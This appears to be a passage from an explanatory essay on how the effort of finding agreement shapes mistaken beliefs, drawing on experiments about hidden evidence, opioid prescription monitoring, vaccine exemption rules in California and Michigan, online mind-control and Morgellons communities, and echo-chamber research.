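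Ruth's husband hears about the doctor who agreed with her and has to guess how many didn't. In theory, he should discount what she tells him. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people do this.

A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. It held back the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

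In one round the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Someone who saw a 150 first and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110, but not the 50 or the 90. The four visible numbers average 130. A careful participant would realise that two numbers were missing and that both must be below 100, and could reasonably guess 70 for each, which brings the estimate back down to 110. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group where the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number.

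Enke measured this neglect on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the missing numbers and 1 means averaging only the visible ones. People who had to work out what was missing scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, but few of them made half the correction. About half the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify their method, and 87% of these either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers.

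People ignored the hidden numbers just as much when the computer held them back at random, which left no bias to correct, so arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty. Six practice tasks with feedback didn't help. A simple reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many participants hadn't thought of them until then.

Ruth has heard her refusals, so her position is more like that of the control group. Those participants saw the favourable and unfavourable numbers on the same screen and gave the unfavourable ones their proper weight. But in September Ruth has to rely on her memory of a refusal she heard in March, and Chen and Heese cite earlier research in which people remembered information selectively.

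Even so, hidden evidence doesn't always hurt the listener. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, had one player, the researcher, choose which sample of evidence to show and another, the evaluator, decide whether to approve. The paper reports that the evaluators' behaviour departed from the theory. Being able to choose the sample always helped the researcher, but it hurt only evaluators who had been leaning against approval. Those who were neutral or leaning towards it did better.

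Ruth and her husband can illustrate why, provided he knows how many doctors she saw. If he is nearly sure at first that she is right, three visits without a "yes" should lower his confidence far more than one, so her extra visits make her failure more informative. If he is doubtful at first, one "yes" from three doctors should persuade him less than a "yes" from the only doctor she saw, so her extra visits make it harder for him to learn that she is right.

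### When asking again produces false confidence

Continued search becomes dangerous when people forget the unfavorable results. If a dictator in Bonn kept drawing until she had five white balls, then forgot all the black ones, she would believe x was 80% likely to be harmless, based on the five white balls alone. But every dictator who tries this succeeds, since even when x is harmful it takes 12 or 13 draws on average, or about four seconds. So x is harmless for only 35% of them. If she had needed 13 draws, the screen would show a 14% chance that x was harmless.

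A charge for each ball might have stopped her before she reached five. The running total would have protected her for free, as long as she believed it. Unlike a charge, a full record of what each doctor said and tested would also help Paul make his case.

An accurate record doesn't help much if people can decide for themselves how far to trust each entry. The dictators knew how many balls of each colour were in the box, but Ruth has no such figures for her doctors. She could remember every refusal and still dismiss them all on the grounds that ordinary doctors don't understand adrenal fatigue. In The Brighter Side of News' *People only pay attention to new information when they want to*, the economist Ryan Oprea concludes from an experiment he co-authored that when people don't know how good a source is, they tend to give it credit for saying what they would like to hear. Thaler's null result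 on good news is a reason to doubt that this happens with every subject, but Ruth's situation meets both of the likely conditions for it, since she cares about the belief and can't check her advisers' accuracy.

The choice of adviser can also matter when people are shown the probabilities. Innocenti and Rohde (2025), in *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, asked a large sample of the German public how much money to put into a shared pot. Contributing was worthwhile for the group if the pot's return was high and wasteful if it was low, and nobody knew which it was. Some participants could get one free report from either of two biased sources. One source usually reported a low return but occasionally proved that it was high, and the other did the reverse.

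Of those offered a report, 87% took one, and 65% of these chose the source that usually reported a low return. On average they contributed less than people who had no access to reports, and more of them contributed nothing, even though the experimenters had told them the correct probability after each report. Innocenti and Rohde attribute this partly to the discouraging news most people received from their chosen source. Whether it harmed the group depended on the size of the returns and how one measured efficiency.

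Selfish participants were more likely than others to pick the second source, which usually recommended contributing, even though the first could have given them an excuse to keep their money. Only the second source could prove that contributing was pointless, because it reported a low return only when the return really was low. By the same reasoning, Ruth should give far more weight to a "yes" from a sceptical endocrinologist than to one from a practitioner who sells adrenal supplements, who would probably have said "yes" to anybody.

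## Doctor shopping and what hassle prevents

Researchers studying patients' searches have to work from the records that some searches leave behind, because they can't watch every step the way Chen and Heese watched people draw balls from a box. Most of these records concern doctor shopping, which means visiting several doctors until one gives the diagnosis, drug or certificate the patient wants.

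### Drugs, certificates and diagnoses

People who shop for doctors want different things, and only some of them want a belief confirmed. A man who shops for opioids, such as morphine or oxycodone, wants pills to take or sell. He doesn't have to believe he is ill, and he needs a doctor's agreement only because a pharmacist will act on it. A mother who wants to excuse her child from school vaccinations has usually made up her mind about vaccines already and needs a signature to satisfy the school. Ruth, however, wants a doctor to tell her she has adrenal fatigue so that she can go on believing it.

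Ruth is also the hardest of them to study. Pharmacies record the opioids they dispense and schools record exemptions, so researchers can count both. From an insurer's files, researchers might learn that Ruth saw three hormone specialists in a year, but not what she hoped to hear. If she then stopped, the files would look the same whether she couldn't face another appointment or the third specialist had convinced her.

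The cases of drugs and certificates are still useful because they show how many people give up when a "yes" becomes harder to get, and something about who those people are, but not whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### Letting doctors see earlier prescriptions

Nearly every US state runs a prescription drug monitoring program, a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that its pharmacies dispense. A doctor who looks up a new patient can see whether other doctors have already prescribed the same painkiller this month. The earliest programs used carbon copies and mainly served the police. Later programs went online, but few doctors used them when it was optional. In the first year of Florida's voluntary database, fewer than one doctor in ten created a login.

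*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) compared states where doctors could choose whether to check a prescription monitoring database with ten states that required them to check it in at least some circumstances. The data were prescription claims from 2007 to 2013 under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. The voluntary databases had no effect on misuse. Where checks were mandatory, the share of people who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Mandatory checks had no such effect on statins or antidepressants, which people have little reason to seek from several doctors.

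Buchmueller and Carey also counted visits that doctors billed as first appointments with new patients. This count measures searching more closely because it includes visits to doctors who refused to prescribe. The share of people with four or more such visits in six months fell by 15%. Medicare paid for those visits, and the economists estimate that mandatory checks in every state would save it $174 million every six months.

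So some shoppers gave up, or at least shopped less, while others went to other states, since states rarely shared their data. After a state introduced mandatory checks, its residents got more of their opioids from out-of-state prescribers. Opioid poisonings fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The checks worked mainly by making doctors more likely to refuse. They could do this because the databases record the prescriptions an opioid shopper has obtained, and a string of them looks suspicious. Ruth's record would be a string of refusals, which these databases don't hold, so a patient turned away by six doctors would look the same as one who had never asked. Some of the product designs discussed later would record refusals instead.

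### When the doctor has the hassle

A mandatory check gives the doctor information, but it also takes time. That time is a hassle cost, meaning effort or delay that a procedure imposes. Either the information or the hassle could explain why doctors prescribed less.

Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, separated the effect of hassle from the effect of information. In July 2012, Kentucky began to require a database check before almost any opioid prescription. The share of prescribers with a login to the database rose from about a third to 95% within a few months. Alpert and colleagues used a large insurer's claims to compare emergency departments in Kentucky with those in 34 states that had no such requirement. Emergency departments suited this comparison because staff assign patients to doctors, so patients can't pick a doctor known for prescribing opioids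 freely.

The method depends on patients who had not filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. When a doctor looks up one of these patients, the record shows no recent opioid prescriptions and so gives no reason to refuse. If these patients still get fewer opioids, something other than the information must be responsible, and the obvious candidate is the hassle of logging in.

These patients' chance of leaving with an opioid prescription fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about 7%. It fell by 3.5 points, or about 11%, among patients with a recent opioid prescription, and by nearly 9 points, or 20%, among those who had recently used three or more prescribers or pharmacies, so doctors were clearly reading the records as well.

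To separate the two effects, Alpert and colleagues treated the fall among patients with clean records as the effect of hassle, and the extra fall among patients with a recent prescription as the effect of information. The extra fall was 1.9 points (the rounded figures above would suggest 2.0). Patients with a recent prescription made 38% of the visits, so information lowered the overall rate by about 0.7 points. The total fall was 2.3 points, of which information accounted for 31% and hassle for 69%.

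That split is less firm than it looks because it depends on how the shares are calculated. A footnote in the paper reports that information and hassle each explain about half of the change if information's share is calculated for each group of diagnoses and then averaged. But that average is heavily influenced by the 6% of visits for conditions such as fractures. Total prescribing for those conditions hardly changed, so information's share of the change comes out at 1,200%. Adding up the percentage points across diagnoses before dividing gives information a share of about 27%, close to the headline figure.

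The estimate also depends on an adjustment for Kentucky's prescribing, which was already falling before 2012. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect more than doubles. The 69% includes every effect other than information about the patient, so part of it may come from doctors becoming more cautious because the new law reminded them that the state could see what they prescribed. Alpert and colleagues think this effect was small, because the database had existed since 1999. The history of these programs also fits their explanation. Older programs that made doctors fill in triplicate paper forms reduced opioid use. The first electronic databases removed the paperwork and had very little effect. Mandatory checks added hassle again and reduced opioid use again.

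The most encouraging result for the hypothesis comes from Alpert and colleagues' comparison of conditions that generally call for an opioid (fractures and kidney stones) with conditions that generally don't (headaches, sprains and low back pain). Among patients with clean records, prescribing didn't change for the first group and fell by 4.5 percentage points for the second. Doctors put up with the login when they thought the patient needed the drug, and otherwise often didn't bother. Patients with clean records also made almost 15% fewer emergency visits over the following year, although the claims data don't show how much pain they were in.

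Making the database effortless to use could therefore do harm. Alpert and colleagues estimate that removing the hassle entirely would raise opioid prescribing for those unsuitable conditions by at least 7%.

But this hassle fell on doctors. Patients had no extra form to fill in and no further to travel, and the number of emergency visits barely changed. In terms of Ruth's search, the login lowered *p*, the chance of a "yes", but didn't change *c*, her cost of asking. It also improved the choice of which patients got painkillers, because the doctor had just examined the patient and had the training to judge whether a painkiller was worth two minutes at a keyboard. When Ruth decides whether to book another appointment, she has no such examination or training to rely on, and can only weigh the cost against how strongly she wants or believes the answer.

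The Kentucky evidence does support a related idea, that advisers agree less often and more selectively when saying "yes" takes more work than saying "no". But the extra work doesn't always make them more selective. Alpert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which insurers required doctors to request approval before prescribing certain drugs, and doctors then prescribed them less both to patients who needed them and to patients who didn't.

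### Letters for school in California

Parents who want a vaccine exemption take on more of the hassle themselves. Until 2016, parents in California could send an unvaccinated child to school by citing personal beliefs. A law passed in 2015, after a measles outbreak at Disneyland, ended this. From July 2016, a child who attended ordinary classes without the required vaccines needed a letter from a licensed doctor saying vaccination wasn't safe for that child. The law didn't list the conditions that qualified, and local health officials had no power to reject a letter.

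Devitt (2018) reports in *Study Examines Fallout of California Vaccine Exemption Law* that the share of kindergartners with medical exemptions rose from 0.2% to 0.7% in two years. Genuine medical reasons can't have more than tripled in that time. In interviews Devitt describes, health officials complained about exemptions written by cardiologists, dermatologists and surgeons, and about doctors who advertised exemptions online. One doctor had switched from permanent exemptions to three-month ones and charged $300 for each renewal. Another wrote a temporary exemption that ran until July 2030.

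Parents shared the names of these "vaccine-friendly" doctors by word of mouth and in closed Facebook groups, according to KFF Health News' *Exemptions Surge As Parents And Doctors Do ‘Hail Mary’ Around Vaccine Laws* (2019). One doctor had written more than a third of the 486 medical exemptions in San Diego's main school district. A psychiatrist who ran an anti-ageing clinic had written at least 50, in nearly identical letters, for children in several towns. A parent with a name from Facebook could skip the doctors who would have refused, just as Ruth could with a list of sympathetic practitioners.

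Yet most of the law's effect survived. The share of kindergartners with all their vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.1% over the same two years. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) checked whether this would have happened anyway by comparing California with a weighted mix of other states that had matched it before the law. It estimates that measles vaccination rose by 3.3 percentage points, while personal-belief exemptions fell by 2.4 points and medical exemptions rose by 0.4. By those estimates, doctors' letters replaced only about a sixth of the lost exemptions. A separate comparison of counties puts the proportion at about three-fifths, though overall vaccination still rose by 4.3 points.

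So many parents who would once have signed a form either didn't look for a willing doctor or didn't find one. They may not have changed their minds about vaccines, but those who gave up searching still had to get their children into school, and for most that meant vaccination. Ruth faces no such deadline, so she can give up on doctors and keep her belief.

The parents who persisted lived close together. KFF Health News found 105 schools where at least 10% of kindergartners had medical exemptions, including two in Sebastopol where more than half did. Many of these schools were also among those with the most personal-belief exemptions before the law. Measles spreads within schools, so a rule that stopped most parents statewide could still leave the children of the most determined ones at nearly the same risk as before.

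In 2019 California tightened its rules on the letters doctors write to exempt pupils from vaccines. California Health & Human Services says the state now reviews exemptions from any doctor who writes more than five in a year, and from any school where fewer than 95% of pupils have their vaccines. Since 2021 doctors have had to file new exemptions in a state database. Medical exemptions fell from 1% of kindergartners in 2019–20 to 0.3% two years later, according to CSBA, the state's school boards association, and to 0.1% by 2024–25.

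Vaccination didn't rise in response. The California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025* puts the share of fully vaccinated kindergartners at 93.7%, slightly below the 94.3% of 2019–20. Meanwhile, more children went without vaccines under exceptions that the law had left in place, mainly for pupils who don't attend a classroom. Their share of kindergartners rose from 0.5% in 2016–17 to 3.1% in 2024–25, and nearly three-quarters of them were in public independent-study programs. In El Dorado County, where 38% of kindergartners attend virtual schools, 96% of those in classrooms had all their vaccines, compared with 40% of those in virtual schools.

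Some of the same parents surely used independent study to get around the law, but it's unclear how many, because independent study also expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic for reasons unrelated to vaccines, and the state doesn't know how many pupils it has in these programs altogether. An earlier study, *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions*, found that the original law did not lead to more homeschooling up to 2020.

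Parents do not always turn to sympathetic doctors when they lose nonmedical exemptions. New York State also abolished these exemptions in 2019. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* estimates that vaccination rates outside New York City then rose by 5.5 percentage points in private schools and 0.9 points in public schools, while medical exemptions fell slightly.

### A trip to the health department in Michigan

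Michigan's change to its vaccine exemption process is a cleaner test of hassle, because any parent who wanted an exemption could still get one. Until January 2015, parents could get one at their child's school, which the American Academy of Pediatrics (2021) notes was easier than bringing the child's vaccinations up to date. After that, they had to attend an in-person education session at the local health department.

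Exemptions fell by 35% across the state within a year, according to Navin, Largent and McCright, in *Efficient burdens decrease nonmedical exemption rates*. Some local health departments had already required a session before 2015. Exemption rates fell by an average of about 3% in the 12 counties where little changed, and by 22% in the 63 counties where the session was new. (These averages count a county with a hundred pupils the same as Detroit's, which is why they are lower than the statewide figure.) Medical exemptions did not rise to make up the difference.

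The session combined information with hassle, as the Kentucky database did, but the information seems to have changed hardly any minds. Juan Marquez is the medical director for two Michigan counties that have issued 10,000 waivers in ten years. He said in KFF Health News' *Michigan Found a Way To Reduce School Vaccine Waivers. Until It Backfired* that the sessions had changed the minds of perhaps one or two people. Staff elsewhere remembered a few more successes. Lillvis, Willison and Noyes (2020) interviewed people who ran the sessions for *Normalizing inconvenience to promote childhood vaccination*. One recalled a parent who brought her child's vaccinations up to date and sent the nurse a thank-you card and a box of chocolates. But a nurse in the far north said the parents she met were "very firm in how they feel about it".

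If hardly anyone changed their mind in the room, most of the fall must have come from parents who never went. Norm Hess, who heads the state's association of local health departments, describes parents who had forgotten a vaccination and signed the waiver to get through school registration. They wanted to finish the paperwork, not find someone who agreed with them, so they chose the vaccination once the waiver took longer.

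Some health departments held short sessions at several sites for parents seeking vaccine exemptions, while others made parents book ahead, come during working hours and stay longer. Navin and colleagues found no sign that the more burdensome sessions led to fewer exemptions. Having to attend at all deterred the parents who didn't much care, and those who did care would sit through a longer class too.

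The fall didn't last. Masters, Zelner and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Michigan's Administrative Rule Change on Nonmedical Vaccine Exemptions* that the exemption rate among kindergartners dropped by 32% at first, then rose by 26% by 2018, leaving it about 14% below where it had started. The pandemic followed, and WGVU's *Michigan student vaccine exemptions reach 12-year high as waiver rates surge* (2026) reports that the rate among all pupils the state tracks, including seventh-graders and those who change districts, rose from 3.4% in 2020 to 7.1% in 2025–26.

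This doesn't prove that the trip stopped deterring people. The same obstacle will stop fewer people when more of them badly want to get past it, and distrust of vaccines grew a great deal in those years. Without the rule, the rate might now be even higher. Livingston County provides some evidence. It replaced the class with a 20-minute online course but still made parents come in for a signature. State officials expected many applications from other counties. The county's waivers rose, but no faster than those in the rest of Michigan. Either the trip mattered and the class didn't, or by then neither was stopping many people. St. Clair County has since put the whole process online, so its figures over the next few years should help settle the question.

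Another reason Michigan retreated was that the nurses who ran the sessions endured hours of abuse from angry parents. With the state's help, more than 30 counties have been moving away from the in-person class. Full bans on nonmedical exemptions seem to have held up better. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) describes a study in which the effect of a full ban grew over time and peaked after three or four years. Washington ended nonmedical exemptions only for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and the study found a short-term boost there that had partly faded by the fourth year.

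### Who gives up

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) discussed what economists call ordeals, such as long queues, tedious forms and compulsory journeys. Nobody gains from the effort an ordeal demands, but it can still help a benefit reach the right people. Eyal and Herlitz quote an example from the original paper in which a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one applicant and 10 to another. If queuing reduces each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units, the second stays at home. The first still comes out 89 units ahead, and the programme doesn't spend money on someone who hardly needed it.

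Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* applies the idea to health care, where the usual ordeal is waiting. The idea depends on the people who will benefit most also being the most willing to wait. This is plausible for a hip replacement, since someone in constant pain is willing to wait longer than someone with an occasional ache.

With beliefs, the presumption can fail badly. How much hassle Ruth will put up with depends on how much she wants to hear "yes", and wanting it doesn't make it any more likely that her adrenal glands are failing. Her neighbour read about adrenal fatigue last week and is mildly curious whether he has it. A 100-dollar fee stops him, but he would have come to little harm if a doctor had agreed with him, because he might have tried a supplement for a month and lost interest. Ruth pays the fee, although she is at greater risk because she would take adrenal extracts for years.

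Michigan looks a lot like this. The trip to the health department deterred parents who had no strong view, so the nurses saw the ones who did. In California, the schools with the most exemptions before the law often had the most after it.

Hassle still protects people with mild motives, who are usually far more numerous than people with strong ones. A child whose parents couldn't be bothered to collect a waiver is as well protected from measles as any other vaccinated child. A strong motive also sometimes comes from being right. Paul's adrenal insufficiency won't go away if he ignores it. As he gets weaker and loses weight, he has more reason to insist on another test, whereas someone who is tired because of a bad year at work may recover and forget about it. But illness also makes a two-hour drive and a morning in a waiting room harder for Paul than for a healthy person with a false belief,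 so the patient with the most to gain may be the first to give up.

If ordeals mostly stop people who only half want the answer, those are the people whose behaviour will change once asking becomes easy. Ruth was going to keep looking anyway. Her neighbour would never have paid 100 dollars to discuss adrenal fatigue with anyone, but he will ask if it's free.

### What the deterred patient misses

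Any obstacle that keeps Ruth at home also keeps some patients from finding out that their first doctor was wrong. If a fee had kept 100 patients in Jahanzeb's German cancer study at home, roughly 57 of them would have missed better treatment. The true loss might be smaller, since patients who seek a second opinion despite the trouble may have better reason to doubt their first doctor than patients whom a fee would deter. Most of the German patients had a confirmed illness and wanted to know what to do about it, so the figure is weak evidence about patients like Ruth.

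A rough calculation shows where the balance lies for her and Paul. The 100 patients from the first section were all told "no", 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. Suppose, as before, that each new doctor says "yes" to 10% of those who don't have the disease and 80% of those who do, that the doctors' answers are independent, and that patients keep asking until one says "yes".

| Further visit | Mistaken patients who hear "yes" | Wrongly dismissed patients who hear "yes" |
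|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 16 |
| Second | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Third | 6.5 | 0.6 |

The first additional visit corrects twice as many errors as it creates. By the third, almost everyone like Paul has his diagnosis, and nearly all the patients who newly find a doctor to agree with them are like Ruth. A cost that stopped patients only after one additional opinion would therefore do a lot of good and little harm. Ordinary search costs can also deter patients from getting that one additional opinion. A consultation fee is as high for the first additional opinion as for the tenth, and anyone it deters at the start loses the most useful one.

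The calculation generously assumes that four doctors in five would recognise Paul's disease, though his own doctor has already missed it. If only one in ten would, the first three further visits produce about 2, 1.8 and 1.6 correct diagnoses, against the same 8, 7.2 and 6.5 mistaken ones. Each visit then produces about four mistaken diagnoses for every correct one, and there is no point at which hassle would stop Ruth without also stopping Paul. Whether the hassle is worth having would depend on how much worse it is to leave adrenal insufficiency untreated, which can be fatal, than to treat a condition that doesn't exist.

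## Online forums and the lower cost of finding people who agree

Kentucky, California and Michigan made it harder to get a "yes", whereas the internet made it easier for almost every belief at once, years before anyone could ask a chatbot. If the difficulty of finding agreement had been keeping mistaken beliefs in check, those beliefs should have spread or hardened as people went online.

The rarer a belief is, the more the internet reduced the effort of finding someone who shares it. Suppose one adult in 100,000 is convinced that a government agency controls his thoughts. A man with this belief would have to ask 100,000 strangers, on average, to find one who shared it. About 2,600 adults in the United States would hold the belief, and a search engine could lead him to some of them in seconds. If he also thinks taxes are too high, and 40% of adults agree, he needs to ask only two or three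 people, so the internet saves him little effort. Its effect should therefore be easiest to see in rare beliefs.

### Ten websites about mind control

Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006), in *'Mind Control' Experiences on the Internet*, studied ten websites by people who believed someone was controlling their minds. One blamed the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and a "telepathic amplifier", another blamed transmitters belonging to the Dutch government, and a third blamed her husband's associates and some ex-military neighbours. Three psychiatrists who didn't know what the study was about read the ten accounts, along with 30 by people who had cancer, had depression or were being stalked. All three judged all ten mind-control accounts delusional. Seven of the ten people mentioned contact with psychiatric services, so most had probably already heard a professional disagree.

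The ten authors were also in touch with one another, or at least read the same things. They disagreed about who was controlling them but cited the same evidence, including the CIA's MKULTRA project, which did test drugs on people without their knowledge, and a scientific paper on how people hear pulsed electromagnetic energy. A handful of people with websites were supplying reasons like these for a very unpopular belief, as Williams's rationalization markets do for popular ones.

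Bell and colleagues also mapped the links between sites. On average it took 1.6 links to get from one site to another, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size. Two sites that were both connected to a third had a 16% chance of being connected to each other, compared with 1% in the random network and 59% to 75% in three ordinary social networks. These figures are weaker evidence of a community than they appear, because the researchers found some of the accounts by following links from related pages and then counted only the links that the ten authors had made. A sample gathered this way will look close-knit and centred on a few sites even if the wider web isn't, so the shared evidence is a better sign of contact.

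In the study, Bell and colleagues mainly questioned the definition of a delusion. The American diagnostic manual of the time excluded any belief accepted by other members of a person's "culture or subculture". They pointed out that, by this rule, someone could "cure" a delusion by going online and finding people who shared it. The rule made sense only while people with delusions were usually the only ones who held them, which is roughly what the search-cost hypothesis assumes about rare beliefs in general.

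It is much harder to say whether finding others who shared them made the delusions worse. Neuroanthropology's *Demons on the Web* (2008) quotes press interviews with people on both sides. Derrick Robinson, a janitor in Cincinnati, had suspected there were others like him. "It was a big relief to find the community," he said, and he went on to lead a campaign group, Freedom from Covert Harassment and Surveillance. A clinician argued that a delusion will eventually fade if nothing keeps reinforcing it. If the clinician is right, a website that reinforces it every day could do real damage. But he was giving an opinion, and Robinson already held his belief when he went looking for others.

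People also developed and held on to such delusions long before there were websites. Bell and colleagues recall James Tilly Matthews, whose apothecary published a book in 1810 about his belief that a pneumatic machine called the "air loom" was controlling him. Meeting others with similar beliefs may even help some people by making them less frightened and lonely, but Bell and colleagues left open whether it did. Their study has no measurements from before the people it examined went online, and no comparison group of people with similar delusions who never found each other.

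### Morgellons and the problem of counting believers

People who say they have Morgellons report sores that won't heal, crawling or stinging sensations, and fibres coming out of their skin. According to the case report *Doctor, You Must Examine My Creature Collection!*, Mary Leitao, a biologist, coined the name in 2002 after repeatedly finding fibres in her son's skin. That year, a new foundation began registering people with similar symptoms. *Insights into the Medical Evaluation of Ekbom Syndrome* notes that more cases appeared once descriptions were on the internet, and calls Morgellons one of the first illnesses to spread socially online, a "folie à internet".

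Most of the medical evidence points to a delusion. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied 115 people in California who said they had Morgellons, and its results, published in 2012, supported a psychiatric explanation. Its report, *Clinical, Epidemiologic, Histopathologic and Molecular Features of an Unexplained Dermopathy*, says many dermatologists regard the condition as another name for delusional parasitosis, the false belief that one is infested with parasites. *Morgellons disease, illuminating an undefined illness* (Harvey, Bransfield and colleagues, 2009), which Leitao co-wrote, set out to distinguish the two. Yet even that paper says that, strictly speaking, the only "proven" patient was the child who first received the label. Everyone else had taken the label from old medical descriptions, from a 1674 passage by Sir Thomas Browne quoted online, or from practitioners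 who used similar sources.

The internet spread the name Morgellons, but it may not have created many new believers, because the details of a delusion change over time while its theme stays much the same. *Skin Deep*, another case report, explains that people with delusions of infestation used to blame scabies, typhus or pests, and that threads and fibres are a recent addition. Suppose 1,000 people develop a delusion of infestation each year, and all of them blame insects. If a website then describes fibres, and 300 of the next year's 1,000 blame those, recorded cases of Morgellons rise from zero to 300 even though the number of people developing the delusion each year hasn't changed.

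To show that finding people who agree more easily caused more people to develop delusions of infestation, researchers would need to count everyone with such a delusion, whatever they called it, before and after the internet arrived. Ideally they would compare places that went online at different times. Neither counts of people who use the new name nor a case report about one patient can show this effect.

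A new name could still do harm even if it created no new believers. Antipsychotic drugs usually help once a doctor has ruled out other causes, but someone whose online friends all call the condition an infection has a reason to refuse the drugs. *Public perception of Morgellons disease* (Huang, Smith and Feldman, 2025) reports that the controversy has continued since the government study, and that a 2019 documentary attacked the psychiatric explanation. But some people who find the label online will have an ordinary skin disease that a doctor missed, and they may be better off for having kept looking, as Paul would be.

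The internet clearly made it easy for people with rare beliefs to find others who agree, and it gave them a shared name and shared evidence. This plausibly makes such beliefs harder to give up, but the case studies can't show that more people hold them.

### Like-minded clusters in politics

Common beliefs are much easier to study because researchers can recruit thousands of people who hold them. Most of this research is about echo chambers, settings where people mostly encounter views like their own, which reinforces those views. These are separate claims, and there is better evidence that people cluster with others who agree than that clustering reinforces their views.

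In *The echo chamber effect on social media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 100 million posts and interactions by over a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated network popular on the right. They scored each user's leaning on a topic, then compared it with the average score of the people that user interacted with. On vaccines, for example, they scored nearly 222,000 Facebook users by whether they "liked" posts from pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine pages, and connected any two users who had commented on the same post. People who argued under a post would therefore also count as connected.

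Facebook users interacted mostly with people who shared their leaning on vaccines, and Twitter users did so on abortion. When Cinelli and colleagues simulated a rumour spreading through these connections, it mainly reached people who leaned the same way as whoever started it. Reddit and Gab, however, each had a single large community, leaning left on Reddit and right on Gab, and a simulated rumour reached much the same audience whoever started it. Cinelli and colleagues note that this could mean these sites had no echo chambers, or that each was one big echo chamber.

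That ambiguity is typical of the field. In *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 studies to find out why researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist, and how much the answer depends on how each study measured them and where it took place.

People might also form clusters by choosing what to read. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) separated what a search engine offers from what its users choose. They recruited 276 American volunteers in 2018 and 459 in 2020 to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The researchers also recorded which results the volunteers clicked and which other sites they visited. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans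 did. The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| News they clicked on in those results | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| News they visited by any route | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats nearly the same mix of news, but they chose different sites to visit. Age and search wording partly explained the small gap in results. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for the wording of their searches. Even after that adjustment, strong Republicans clicked on more right-leaning sites than independents did. Strong Democrats showed a comparable preference for left-leaning sites in their browsing as a whole, but not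 in the search results they clicked.

These gaps are small on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. The largest, 0.21, is about the distance between *Salon* and *Jacobin*, two left-wing publications. A click also doesn't prove that someone wants to hear they are right, since people may go to the sites they trust. But a few people had habits very different from the average. In both years, about 12% of participants made 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites.

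### Less agreement on Facebook

The best way to test whether agreement strengthens common beliefs is to change how much agreement people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) did this with 23,377 American Facebook users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Researchers from Meta, Facebook's owner, took part, but the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

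For a randomly chosen half of the users, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. These posts fell from 53.7% of what they saw to 36.2%, or from 143 posts a day to 92. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because many of the like-minded posts were replaced by posts from sources with no clear leaning.

Reducing the like-minded posts in people's feeds made no measurable difference to what they thought. The surveys covered eight outcomes, including hostility to the other party, how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out an effect of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. They also found no effect among people who had started with the most like-minded feeds.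 Participants apparently didn't make up for the loss by reading more like-minded news elsewhere, but on Facebook they became more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they did see.

The experiment has limits. Reducing agreement for three months may not undo the effects of years of it, and adding agreement might have a bigger effect than removing it. Politics made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw. The feed also showed people posts they hadn't asked for, whereas Ruth goes looking for agreement. Extreme cases were in the minority, but about a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users, or nearly 48 million people, got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

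In *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined nine survey measures of polarization among Americans into an index. The measures included how much warmer people felt towards their own party than the other one, and how often they voted for the same party for president and for Congress. If the internet were the main cause, polarization should have grown fastest among the people who used it most. In 2012, about 80% of adults under 40 used social media, compared with less than 20% of those aged 75 and over. But between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.05 among the younger group and by 0.38 among the older one.

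The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, extends the data to 2016 with eight measures and reaches the same conclusion. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the three economists report that the index rose twice as much among people over 65 as among those aged 18 to 39. They don't rule out that young people who became more partisan online might have influenced their grandparents, or pushed politicians and television channels towards the extremes, but these indirect effects would have to be very large compared with the direct one.

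Other studies did find that the internet increased polarization. Boxell and colleagues cite work by Lelkes and others, who used differences in state laws that made it easier or harder to lay broadband cables. This is close to an ideal test of easier access, and they found that it increased hostility between parties. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* also reports that internet use and social media use both increased polarization in established democracies.

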